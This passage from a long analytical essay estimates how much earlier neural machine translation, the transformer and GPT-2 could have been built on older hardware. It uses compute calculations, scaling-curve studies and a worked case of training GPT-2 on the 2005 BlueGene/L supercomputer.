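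Subword units have a similar history. A network has to score every word it might produce, so builders limited the vocabulary. Google's 2014 system wrote "UNK" for any word outside its 80,000-word vocabulary. In 2015 Sennrich and colleagues proposed building words from fragments. Their method starts from single letters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so common words end up whole and rare ones remain in several pieces. They adapted it from a data-compression algorithm published in 1994.

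Word fragments would have helped on old machines too. The 80,000-word output layer used 57% of the compute in the 2014 run. Replacing it with 30,000 fragments would have cut the total by about a third, minus the extra compute for slightly longer sentences. The field could have eased its hardware shortage with this unused idea, but only someone already training such networks had a reason to look for it.

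### A field with other tools

Translation researchers had good reasons to work on phrase-based systems instead of neural ones. Phrase-based systems ran on ordinary computers, had free software that many groups shared, and were useful to paying customers. By 2010 a neural translator would have had to compete with a method that hundreds of people had been improving for years, and the first attempts would probably have lost, as Google's single network did.

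Loyalty to the old tools hardly slowed the change once neural systems began to win. Koehn reports that WMT, the field's annual contest, received one purely neural entry in 2015, which was competitive but lost to the statistical systems. In 2016 a neural system won in almost every language pair, and in 2017 nearly all the entries were neural. Sennrich's lecture slides, *Neural Machine Translation* (2016), compare results on one English-to-German test. The University of Edinburgh's phrase-based systems improved from 20.3 BLEU in 2013 to 21.5 in 2016, while the neural score rose from 18.9 for Montreal's 2015 system to 24.7 for Edinburgh's 2016 system.

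Translation researchers switched to neural networks within two years, so they were not dogmatically opposed to them and would follow a demonstration. We can't infer much from this about whether they would have funded one. The demonstration came largely from neural-network researchers, who started soon after AlexNet had made large networks on graphics cards respectable. Some of the delay in translation was therefore probably due to the delay in image recognition. If AlexNet had appeared in 2009, a network like Google's might have followed by 2011.

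Several groups built end-to-end neural translators between 2013 and 2014. Under the simple model of repeated discovery, this also suggests a short delay, but the evidence is weak because the groups read each other's papers. We can infer little about how hard the idea was to find from the sixteen years between Forcada and Ñeco's design and its reinvention, because for most of that time nobody who found it could have done much with it.

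With the 2014 recipe and forty GTX 280 cards, at a total cost of roughly $26,000, the earliest feasible date is 2009, about five years before it happened. The cards had been on sale since 2008, but there wasn't enough public parallel text until 2009. Someone with the know-how of 2017 could have beaten a plain phrase-based system using the text available in the early 2000s. Hardware would then have been the limit, which puts the date at about 2006 with a single graphics card, or perhaps 2002 with a room of ordinary PCs. The range is therefore 2002 to 2009, and for most of the wait after 1997 the main constraint was the lack of affordable compute.

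## The transformer: would the idea have helped on older machines?

In 2017 eight researchers working at Google removed the recurrent network from neural translation, kept the attention, and called the result the transformer (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, *Attention Is All You Need*). GPT-2, GPT-3 and most large language models since have used the same design. The graphics cards of 2010 could have run the original experiments. It is harder to say how much the idea would have helped on still older machines, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

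### From one word at a time to all at once

An LSTM reads a sentence in order and updates a memory *c* at each word:

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ × *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ × (new content)

The gate *f* sets how much of the old memory to keep, and *i* sets how much new content to add. Both gates depend on the current word and on the network's output from the previous step. A 30-word sentence therefore takes 30 steps, and a second processor can't start on step 30 until the first has finished step 29.

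A transformer works on all the words together. It turns the list of numbers for each word into three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. To update one word, it multiplies that word's query *q* by the key *k* of every word, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. The scores then become weights that add up to 1:

weight of word *j* = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ ÷ √*d*) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all words)

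Here *d* is the length of the keys. The word's new list is the average of all the values, using these weights. Translation networks had used similar attention since 2014 to link words in two languages, but here it links words within the same sentence. In "My flight is delayed", the network can connect "delayed" directly to "flight". Each layer does this eight times with different learned numbers, then passes each word's list through two ordinary layers. Since none of this depends on word order, the network also adds a pattern of numbers to each word's list to mark its position.

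Most of the other parts came from earlier work, including dropout (2012), Adam (2014), word fragments (2015), residual connections (2015) and layer normalisation (2016).

The transformer had two advantages over the LSTM. It let the computer process a whole sentence in parallel, and it let information pass between any two words in one step, where an LSTM has to carry it through every word in between. An ordinary 1990s PC did arithmetic more or less one operation at a time, so parallel processing would barely have helped. Even on a GPU this advantage is limited, because a programmer can keep the chip busy with an LSTM by running many sentences side by side until the memory is full. On older machines, the transformer would therefore have helped mainly if it learned more from the same amount of arithmetic.

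### Ten weeks on sixteen gaming cards

Vaswani and colleagues used one computer with eight P100s, Nvidia cards for data centres that came out in 2016. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up all the training runs in their paper, including the tests of variants, and got about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The GTX 580, the card that trained AlexNet, has a peak speed of 1.581 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Sixteen of them at full speed would have needed

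4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (16 × 1.581 × 10¹²) = 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

The realistic figure depends on utilisation. The smaller of the two main models, the base model, has about 63 million parameters that take part in the arithmetic. It trained for 100,000 steps on 25,000 word pieces in each language per step:

6 × 63 × 10⁶ × 25,000 × 100,000 = 9.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The eight P100s took twelve hours to do this, a utilisation of about 26%. At the same utilisation, the sixteen older cards would have needed about ten weeks for all the experiments, compared with three weeks for the P100s.

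The paper's figure for the base model is higher, at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That equals twelve hours at 90% of the cards' peak speed, so it reflects how long the cards ran and overstates how many operations they performed. Counted the same way, the two larger models alone would come to 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than Barnett's total for the whole paper. Barnett's total is therefore probably closer to the number of operations performed.

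Sixteen GTX 580 cards cost about $8,000, not including the computers to hold them. Linking the cards would have wasted some of their speed, but most of the runs were independent tests of variants of the base model, so each could have used a single card. One card would have trained a base model in about 27 days. The model's parameters, gradients and Adam's running averages take up about 1 GB, which leaves room on a 3 GB card for small batches of sentences.

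The base model, which mattered most, scored 27.3 BLEU from English to German, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier system, a group of several networks. Training it took about twice the compute of one AlexNet and less than half that of one of Google's 2014 translation networks. Most of the necessary English–French text had been public since about 2009. Someone with the 2017 recipe and roughly $10,000 to $15,000 could therefore have built a transformer that translates well as early as around 2010, about seven years before it appeared.

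### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper they have since revised, measured how the transformer's lead over the LSTM changes with compute. They trained both kinds of network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the web. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each kind, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss that a given amount of compute *C* could achieve:

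loss = 1.9 + *A* × *C*^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The larger α is, the faster the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

| Network | *A* | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer in the style of 2017 | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The compute-equivalent gain follows from asking how much compute each network needs for the same loss. For the modern transformer it comes to roughly

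gain = 0.00024 × *C*^0.28

where *C* is the compute of the LSTM. Ten times more compute nearly doubles the gain. Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 at the small end of their range, 29 at a lower loss, about 77 at the compute levels of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023. The last figure is for the 2017-style transformer, with a division of compute between parameters and text that researchers recommended in 2020. The others are for the modern version.

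The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the transformer would have helped on an older machine. The table assumes a month of training at 30% utilisation and converts the gain into years of hardware progress, counting two years per doubling.

| Machine | Compute in a month (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | Equivalent hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III, 1 GHz (2000) | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 5 | 5 years |
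| One 8800 GTX (2006) | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 18 | 8 years |
| One GTX 580 (2010) | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 27 | 10 years |
| Eight P100s (2016) | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 80 | 13 years |

The two curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, and below that the LSTM is the better choice. The network that read zip codes in 1989 used less than a hundredth of that amount. In 1989, the transformer would have been worse than the LSTM on any machine a laboratory could afford, and even in 2000 it would have cut the compute needed on a PC by a factor of only about five.

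A gain of five would still have been welcome, but people might not have noticed it. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, which would have taken a Pentium III three months, the curves give a loss of 5.3 for the LSTM and 4.7 for the transformer. The LSTM gives the correct next token a typical probability of 0.5%, and the transformer 0.9%. Neither could write a coherent paragraph. The difference in loss, 0.6, is also no larger than the effect of one bad setting. When Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM with the dropout that earlier researchers had recommended, its loss was 6.5, against 5.9 without dropout. Someone who tried an early transformer with one such mistake could easily have concluded that it was no improvement.

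Most of the later refinements to the transformer are small and don't depend on scale in this way. Gundlach and colleagues tested them by removing one at a time from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. A better way to encode word positions gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.44, a newer activation function 1.17, and a better placement of the normalisation layers 1.87. Different schedules for shrinking the learning steps made less than 5% difference. The separate gains, including the step from LSTM to transformer, multiply to 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9. The improvements partly overlap, as did the methods that Karpathy added to the 1989 network. Multiplying published gains to work out how early a system could have run therefore gives a date that is too early.

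### How firm the curves are

These were small runs. By a rough count, the largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 29 requires extending its curve somewhat, the 77 several hundredfold, and the 352 about a hundred thousandfold. The first row of the table extends the curve in the other direction. The two exponents differ by 0.026, and small errors in them have large effects over such distances. When Gundlach and colleagues changed this difference by a quarter either way and kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, their estimate of the total gain from all methods by 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860, around a central value of 3,360.

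The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to enlarge transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on enlarging LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate equally carefully for both and checked that two LSTM layers did no better than one, but they accept that better settings could shrink the gap or even change the exponents. Their LSTM adjusted its parameters using stretches of 32 tokens, while the transformer used 128, and a longer stretch might have helped the LSTM. But 128 tokens is very short for a transformer, which tends to benefit more from long passages, so the experiment may understate the transformer's advantage on books or articles.

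The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) cite speech research in which LSTMs beat transformers at small scales and lost to them at larger ones. They also tested several later methods on two sizes of a small language model. The methods they had classed as dependent on compute made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about the same.

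### Seven times or sixty?

Other estimates of the transformer's gain differ widely, largely because they compare different things. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to 231 published language models from 2012 to 2023, a little under half of them transformers.

| Estimate | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 7.2 (range 3.3 to 45.7) | All other designs in their data |
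| Hernandez and Brown | 61 | Google's 2014 translation network |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 20 to 50 | Groups of convolutional translation networks |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 7.9 to 352 | One LSTM, at increasing compute |

Gundlach and colleagues support their estimate of 77 with one of 60, which they credit to Ho and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2. The 60 probably comes from a result they quote from Hernandez and Brown, who found that a transformer needed 61 times less compute than Google's 2014 network to translate English into French equally well. That gain reflects three years of progress, including attention and word fragments, which LSTM translators had also adopted by 2017.

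The 7.2 figure has a different problem, because the formula of Ho and colleagues assumes that the transformer reduces the avoidable loss by the same percentage, 4.6%, at every scale. The formula can therefore show little of the growth that Gundlach and colleagues found, and the gain rises only from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas with changing exponents, which fitted the data about equally well, and they warn that recent methods may bring little or no benefit in much smaller models.

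Sanderson and colleagues calculated their range from the training compute figures in the transformer paper. They divided the compute for groups of convolutional networks by the compute for a single transformer, so the result is weak evidence about LSTMs. (They also label one of the figures English–French, but the paper lists it under English–German.) Google's 2016 LSTM translator, which had attention, is a fairer comparison, and the same paper includes its figures. A single LSTM network used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in training and scored 24.6 BLEU from English to German, while the base transformer scored 27.3 with a seventh of the compute. Since the transformer also translated better, its efficiency gain was more than sevenfold at that scale, although the compute figures reflect hardware time and the two teams used different chips.

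A builder in 2010 could plausibly have gained a factor of 7 to 30 from the transformer, equivalent to six to ten years of hardware progress. The gain would have been hard to miss for anyone who had built a complete transformer and trained it on enough text.

### The compute it takes to find a method

Using a known method takes much less compute than discovering it. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 methods used in two leading open language models of 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments in each method's original paper used.

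| Method | Year | Compute of published experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Word fragments | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| AdamW | 2017 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and text | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ |

About half of the 36 methods used less compute than training GPT-2 did. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow the invention of new methods dramatically. Applied to the past, this suggests that researchers with much older hardware could have found many of these methods.

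But the half includes nine methods whose experiments needed hardly any compute. Most of these are ways to spread the same calculation over many chips, so they still needed a great many machines. The experiments for ZeRO, one of these methods, used hardware with a combined speed of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, equal to more than 30,000 GTX 580 cards. Without such a cluster, nobody could have tested ZeRO or had any use for it.

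The totals also leave out most of the search for the design, because researchers publish the experiments that support their conclusions and rarely list the ideas that failed. "Attention Is All You Need" says in a note that one of its authors tested "countless model variants", and that two others spent long days on new software that greatly sped up the research. If the unpublished runs used ten times as much compute as the published ones, the whole project would have taken sixteen GTX 580 cards a little over two years. That multiple is only an illustration, since Barnett found no data on it and suggests interviewing researchers to get some.

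Barnett counts only the paper that introduced a method, so the transformer's total also excludes the earlier discovery of attention, residual connections and layer normalisation, and the later work that showed the method still helped in larger models. That later work reveals most of the value of a scale-dependent method.

But researchers use the compute they have, and with less of it they would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. Barnett found that the compute behind a typical new method grew 2.5 times a year, while the compute that a dollar buys grew only 1.3 times a year. Some of that growth probably happened because laboratories had more money, not because the problems got harder. So the inventors used at least the published totals, but they might have needed less. However, Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that hurts small models and helps large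 ones would look like a mistake in every small experiment.

### A linear transformer in 1991?

If the central idea had been available for decades, a shortage of ideas could not explain the wait. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, a web page he has since updated, claims that his "fast weight programmers" of 1991 already contained the principle of one kind of transformer. In these systems one network, the slow one, writes the weights of a second, fast network while the input arrives. At each step the slow network produces two lists, *k* and *v*, and adds all the products of their entries to a table of weights *W*:

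*W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + … + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

When a list *q* then passes through the fast network, the output is

*Wq* = *v*₁(*k*₁·*q*) + *v*₂(*k*₂·*q*) + … + *v*ₜ(*k*ₜ·*q*)

This is a sum of values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query. A transformer without the exponential function and the division that makes the weights add up to 1 computes the same sum. Researchers call this version a linear transformer. Schmidhuber describes the two as formally equivalent apart from normalisation, and the algebra supports this.

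However, linear transformers are a later variant, developed to process long texts with less computation. The 2017 transformer keeps every key and value, and its exponential weighting lets it concentrate almost entirely on one word. The 1991 method adds everything into one table of fixed size. With keys of length 64, the table can hold at most 64 associations without mixing them up, which is enough for a sentence but not for a long document. Schmidhuber himself mentions that transformers add learned projections and the exponential weighting. Transformers also stack many layers, which became practical only with residual connections and normalisation.

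His own account of the hardware also weakens the case for an overhang. He writes that computing cost about a million times more in the early 1990s, and that nobody could commercialise such methods until computers got faster. This agrees with the curves of Gundlach and colleagues, in which a transformer has no advantage at 1991 levels of compute. The precursor shows that a good researcher at the time could have found the formula, but it doesn't show that the hardware was good enough to use it throughout the following 26 years.

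### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, question whether anyone needed the transformer at all. They took the LSTM and a simpler relative from 2014, the GRU, and changed the gates so that they depend only on the current word and no longer on the network's previous output. They also removed the function that squeezes the values into a fixed range. Each step then has the form

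*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ × *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

and the computer can work out every *a* and *b* in advance. Two such steps in a row combine into one of the same form:

*h*₂ = *a*₂(*a*₁*h*₀ + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*a*₂*a*₁)*h*₀ + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

A computer with many processors can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, processing 1,024 steps in ten to twenty rounds. Feng and colleagues credit this procedure, the parallel scan, to a 1990 publication. Their simplified GRU has 13% to 33% of the original's parameters, depending on its shape, and they report "surprisingly competitive performance" against recent models, including transformers.

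Theorists have objected that a network whose gates ignore its own state may be unable to track some kinds of change. Feng and colleagues reply that several layers can make up for this, and they cite a modern version of the LSTM that did about as well when its gates ignored its state. A more serious problem for the historical argument is that the transformer's lead is smallest in small models, so simplified recurrent networks could match transformers there and still fall far behind in large models. Gundlach and colleagues left these newer variants out of their comparison, so their curves don't show whether the simplified networks improve with compute as fast as transformers do.

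The simplification was itself a new idea, and nobody in 1997 had much reason to look for it. On a machine with one processor, removing the dependence saves some arithmetic but gains no parallelism, and it gives up a part of the network that seemed useful. By 2017, other groups had also been trying to reduce the number of steps that must follow one another. Vaswani and colleagues list three of their designs: ByteNet, ConvS2S and the Extended Neural GPU. The groups knew of each other's work, so this is only weak evidence of a short delay. Still, it suggests that fast parallel chips had made the problem obvious, and that some design of this kind would have appeared around 2017 without the transformer.

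### If hardware had stopped improving in 2011

Gwern Branwen, who blamed AlexNet's delay on a lack of nerve, has argued that experiments running new methods on old hardware underestimate how much hardware contributed to progress, because they measure only how fast a machine runs the finished method and not how much it helped researchers find that method. If such an experiment shows that hardware accounts for half of the progress, he treats that figure as a minimum.

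Gwern rejects the view that hardware explains only half of the progress since about 2011, when a top graphics card had 3 GB of memory. If it did, the same advances should still have arrived at half the speed even if computers had stopped improving then. Programs that beat every professional at Go would have come some years late, and GPT-4 about a decade after that, trained on cards from 2011. He finds this absurd. He thinks researchers short of compute would have spent their time on hand-made adjustments of no lasting value, or skipped the trial and error that discoveries depend on. Others would have proposed the right idea, tested it on models too small to convince anyone, and been ignored.

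The last of these outcomes fits the measurements of scale-dependent gains well, but the argument is weaker for the transformer than for GPT-4. In Gwern's frozen world, a single card could still have trained the base model in a month, and the improvement in translation would have been obvious. It is less certain that anyone would have got as far as trying it. Attention, residual connections and layer normalisation all came from researchers with newer cards than those of 2011, and nobody has tested how many of these techniques would have been invented without those cards.

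## GPT-2: could a supercomputer of 2005 have trained it?

GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, about 24 times as many as the base transformer of 2017. OpenAI trained it on 40 GB of text from web pages and never published how much compute that took. Dynomight's argument uses 10²¹ FLOP, which is in the middle of a wide range of estimates. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) gives enough detail for another estimate. It reports that OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000 in total. But $8 was the hourly price of a board with four chips, so OpenAI probably used 128 chips.

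| Basis of the estimate | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Six operations per parameter per token, 21 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Two days on 256 TPU v3 chips, an unsourced claim | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| DeepMind's model of the same size, with 14 times as much text | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| Sevilla and colleagues, derivation unclear | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| A week on 32 or 128 TPU v3 chips at 30% utilisation | 0.7 or 2.9 × 10²¹ |

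Much of the spread in the estimates comes from not knowing how many times OpenAI went through its text. The 40 GB of text is about 9 billion tokens, so the lowest estimate already includes two passes. Twelve passes would take 10²¹ FLOP.

### Real speeds on BlueGene/L

dynomight divides 10²¹ FLOP by 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and gets 41 days. That speed is not the machine's peak. Moreira and Salapura (2007), in *The Blue Gene/L Supercomputer*, give a peak of over 360 × 10¹² FLOP/s and 280 × 10¹² on LINPACK, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations. The 41 days therefore assume a utilisation of about 76%, which few real programs reach. The fastest scientific program on the machine, a quantum simulation of molecules called QBox, ran at just over 200 × 10¹² FLOP/s. A prize-winning simulation of the force between quarks ran at 70.9 × 10¹².

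| Speed (10¹² FLOP/s) | 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 (LINPACK) | 8 days | 41 days | 103 days |
| 200 (QBox) | 11 days | 58 days | 145 days |
| 70.9 (quark simulation) | 31 days | 163 days | 408 days |

A transformer spends most of its time multiplying large matrices, as LINPACK does, so it would have suited the machine better than most physics programs do. But the first training program written for the machine would probably not have been as efficient as programs that experts had tuned for prizes. A run of 10²¹ FLOP would plausibly have taken two to five months. The machine passed its acceptance tests at the end of September 2005, so the run could have finished between December 2005 and March 2006.

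In the machine's standard mode, one of the two processors in each node handled only messages. NERSC, an American supercomputing centre, counted only the other processor in its estimates of peak speed. Using this simpler mode would have halved the peak speed, and at QBox's utilisation the training run would have taken about four months.

### Fitting GPT-2 into 512 MB pieces

Each of the 65,536 nodes had 512 MB of memory. Training with Adam stores four numbers for every parameter, so GPT-2 needs 25 GB at 32 bits per number. Each of its 48 layers takes up 490 MB, which would have left almost no room on a node for the intermediate results computed from the text. The builders would have had to split every layer across several nodes.

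The machine was built from 128 midplanes, each a cube of 8 by 8 by 8 nodes. If each midplane had held one copy of GPT-2, each node would have needed 48 MB for its share of the parameters and roughly 120 MB for intermediate results. GPT-2 learned from 512 passages of 1,024 tokens at each step, so each midplane could have processed four passages. The midplanes would then have summed their gradients and applied the same update to every copy of the model.

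At QBox's speed, the arithmetic for one step would have taken 24 seconds. *Overview of the Blue Gene/L system architecture* (Gara, Blumrich and colleagues) reports that each link between neighbouring nodes carried 1.4 gigabits a second in each direction, and that 64 such links crossed each face of a midplane. Passing the gradients between midplanes would have taken about one second. Each node would also have exchanged very roughly 1.5 GB of intermediate results within its midplane, which would have taken eight or nine seconds over one link and less over several. Communication might therefore have lengthened the run by about a third, which is well within the uncertainty about utilisation.

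The number format was no obstacle either. GPT-2 needs no more than 32 bits, and the processors handled 32-bit numbers at the same peak speed as 64-bit ones, whereas modern chips run faster with shorter numbers. Some nodes would certainly have failed during the run, but the operators could bypass a faulty midplane and restart a program from its last saved state.

There is also direct evidence that a network of this size would run on such a machine. Long and Gupta (2008), in *Scalable massively parallel artificial neural networks*, trained a network with 2 billion weights on 1,000 nodes of a BlueGene/L in under half an hour. The network had more parameters than GPT-2, but it only had to recognise 48 characters. Even at peak speed, the run could have used no more than 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of GPT-2's compute. They also limited communication by letting only the neurons at the edges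 of each processor's share exchange values with other processors, which a transformer does not allow. Their experiment shows that researchers could get time on the machine and write training software for it, but it doesn't test the heavy communication that GPT-2 would have needed.

### GPT-2 for $73

With better know-how, training a model as good as GPT-2 takes much less computation. Karpathy's nanochat is a short, freely available program for training language models. Its *Leaderboard* records a run from January 2026 that used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, took 3.04 hours on a computer with eight H100 graphics cards, and cost about $73. The resulting model scored 0.2585 on CORE, which combines 22 tests, compared with 0.2565 for GPT-2.

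The training cost fell by a factor of almost 600 in seven years. If GPT-2 took 10²¹ FLOP to train, the compute-equivalent gain accounts for a factor of 23, and cheaper computing accounts for the other factor of about 26. The gain ranges from 4 to 58 depending on the compute estimate for GPT-2. A factor of two in the gain comes from using about half as much arithmetic per token, and the rest comes from needing only 8.8 billion tokens, each seen once.

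Karpathy credits better hardware, software, text and methods. One of the methods is Muon, which adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together, whereas Adam treats each number separately. In three of every four layers, attention covers only the most recent 1,024 tokens. Extra lists of numbers for individual tokens add 150 million parameters but almost no arithmetic. He took most of these changes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a much smaller model quickly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the contest to compare AI agents' contributions with human progress. Contestants all use the same eight H100s, so new hardware cannot explain their gains. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

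With this recipe, even older supercomputers come within reach. The times below assume the utilisation of the two physics programs, 19% to 54%.

| Machine | Peak speed (10¹² FLOP/s) | Recipe of 2019 (10²¹ FLOP) | Recipe of 2026 (4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI White (2000) | 12 | 5 to 14 years | 11 weeks to 7 months |
| Earth Simulator, Japan (2002) | 41 | 1.4 to 4 years | 3 to 9 weeks |
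| BlueGene/L (late 2005) | 367 | 2 to 5 months | 3 to 7 days |

A supercomputer could have trained GPT-2 in late 2005 at the earliest with the training recipe of 2019, or in about 2000 with that of 2026. The newer recipe cuts the computation needed by a factor of 23, which would equal 9 to 12 years of hardware progress at a fixed budget. It moves the date by only five years because the largest supercomputers became 30 times faster between 2000 and 2005, as governments bought bigger machines as well as better chips.

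The date of 2000 is optimistic, because the 2026 recipe relies partly on data as well as know-how. The January run learned from FineWeb-edu, a collection of web pages that its makers selected with the help of a modern language model. Nobody in 2000 had such a model or most of those pages. The choice of text matters a good deal. When Karpathy switched to another collection in March 2026 and made the network slightly smaller, the training time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

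The comparison with GPT-2 is also close to a tie. Seven identical runs with the new text scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three scored below GPT-2. Later records beat GPT-2 by a wider margin. A 1.80-hour run in March averaged 0.269, using changes that an automated research program had found on a smaller model. It trained on about a quarter fewer tokens than the January run, so it needed roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Apidog, a software company, reports a later record of 1.65 hours and $48. These gains move the date by less than a year.

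### Who had enough text?

dynomight does not discuss the training data, and a reader asks in the comments whether anyone in 2005 could have collected it. OpenAI gathered some 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to and that other users had voted for. Reddit opened in June 2005, a few months before BlueGene/L was complete, so this particular collection was impossible.

Plenty of other text existed. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained language models at Google on up to 2 trillion tokens, more than 200 times as many as GPT-2's text contains. These were not neural networks. The program counted short word sequences and estimated the next word from how often it had followed the preceding ones:

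score = count("my flight is delayed") ÷ count("my flight is")

If the longer sequence never occurred, the program used a shorter one, here "flight is delayed", and multiplied its score by a fixed penalty. Brants and colleagues called this method Stupid Backoff. It needed little enough computation to be used on enormous collections of text, and with more text it came close to the quality of a more refined method.

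Google had the text, but other researchers got much less of it. In 2006 the company published counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web pages, leaving out sequences that occurred fewer than 40 times. These counts are no use for training GPT-2, which learns from continuous passages of 1,024 tokens.

A laboratory could have collected its own pages. At 50 KB each, 8 million pages come to 400 GB, which a connection of 100 megabits a second can download in nine hours, although a crawler that limits its requests to avoid overloading small websites would need longer. GOV2, a public research collection, already held 25 million pages from American government websites in 2004, but a model trained only on those would have produced text in the style of government websites.

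An institution willing to spend some months could have collected enough text, but ensuring its quality would have been harder, because nobody had Reddit's votes to separate good pages from junk. The Open Directory might have worked instead, since its volunteer editors had selected more than 4 million websites by then. No one has trained GPT-2 on text of that kind and period, so we don't know how it would have affected the result.

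Someone with BlueGene/L could therefore have trained GPT-2 in late 2005 or 2006 at the earliest, about 13 years before OpenAI did. That gap depends entirely on the budget. If the machine's $290 million price is spread over five years of use, two to five months on it would have cost $9 million to $26 million, or 200 to 600 times the cost of OpenAI's run at list prices. On OpenAI's budget, GPT-2 could hardly have been trained any earlier, because Google only began renting out TPU v3 chips in 2018.

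### A language model on a Pentium II

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a demonstration on an old computer is weak evidence of when somebody could have trained the model. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes how the company got small language models working on a PC with 128 MB of memory and a Pentium II, a processor that Intel introduced in 1997. The engineers had to rewrite a modern program for a 26-year-old compiler.

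| Parameters | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 260,000 | 39.31 |
| 15 million | 1.03 |
| 1 billion (estimate) | 0.0093 |

The last figure is extrapolated from a piece of the model that fit in memory and from the disk's speed. At that rate, a 130-token paragraph would take almost four hours.

To produce one token, a model needs about two operations per parameter. The middle row therefore implies a speed of

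2 × 15 × 10⁶ × 1.03 = 3.1 × 10⁷ FLOP/s

Learning from a token takes three times as much arithmetic, and a model needs a great many tokens. Training the same small model on 300 million tokens, a modest amount for its size, would have taken this PC

6 × 15 × 10⁶ × 300 × 10⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10⁷) = 8.7 × 10⁸ seconds, or 28 years

Training GPT-2 would have taken the PC a million years. The small models were trained on modern hardware, and EXO Labs copied them onto the PC over a network cable.

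The older meaning of overhang concerns how many copies of an AI the world's computers could run. After training the model for two months, BlueGene/L could in principle have run it at about 65,000 tokens a second, assuming QBox's speed.

### Would the news have been enough?

dynomight's explanation for the 13 years is that nobody knew there was anything to aim for. The post compares GPT-2 to an island full of gold in the Atlantic. The Romans never built ships good enough to reach such a place, but they might well have done so if they had found a chest labelled with its origin. This is a claim about the history in which only the news travels back. Without the news, extra money for language models would probably have bought bigger tables of word counts.

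The figure in the news, 10²¹ FLOP, is right only for a transformer, and builders in 2005 would probably have tried an LSTM. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, an LSTM trained with 10²¹ FLOP only matches a 2017-style transformer trained with less than a hundredth of that. This comparison extrapolates the LSTM curve about ten-thousandfold beyond the experiments, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Still, a laboratory that trusted the news might have spent five months on the world's fastest computer and got a model much worse than promised.

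It would then have had a reason to keep looking, which nobody had in the real 2005. This is the most persuasive part of dynomight's case, and it supports the modest claim that people would have got there before 2019, perhaps by several years, but not a date as early as 2005.

It is hard to say how the search would have gone. Karpathy found that settings tuned on small models did not always carry over to larger ones, and that he had to check them at full size. On BlueGene/L, a full-size check of the 2019 recipe would have taken months, so the laboratory could have run very few.

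dynomight's second claim is the feedback loop, in which cheap compute brought results, researchers and money. Translation gives it some support, because the cost of computing held back neural language models there. The account would be in trouble if a well-equipped group had known what to aim for and still failed, or if results had been promising and compute cheap for years without anyone spending more.

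Google in 2007 comes fairly close to the first of these. It had the text, many computers and a commercial reason to want better language models. It also knew one way to improve them, by counting more words, so dynomight's statement that people "didn't really know how to make them better" is too strong in Google's case. But counting more words still does not produce a model that can continue a story for a page, and nothing in the results pointed towards one that could. Google's example is evidence against the idea that nobody cared about language models, but not against the rest of the explanation.

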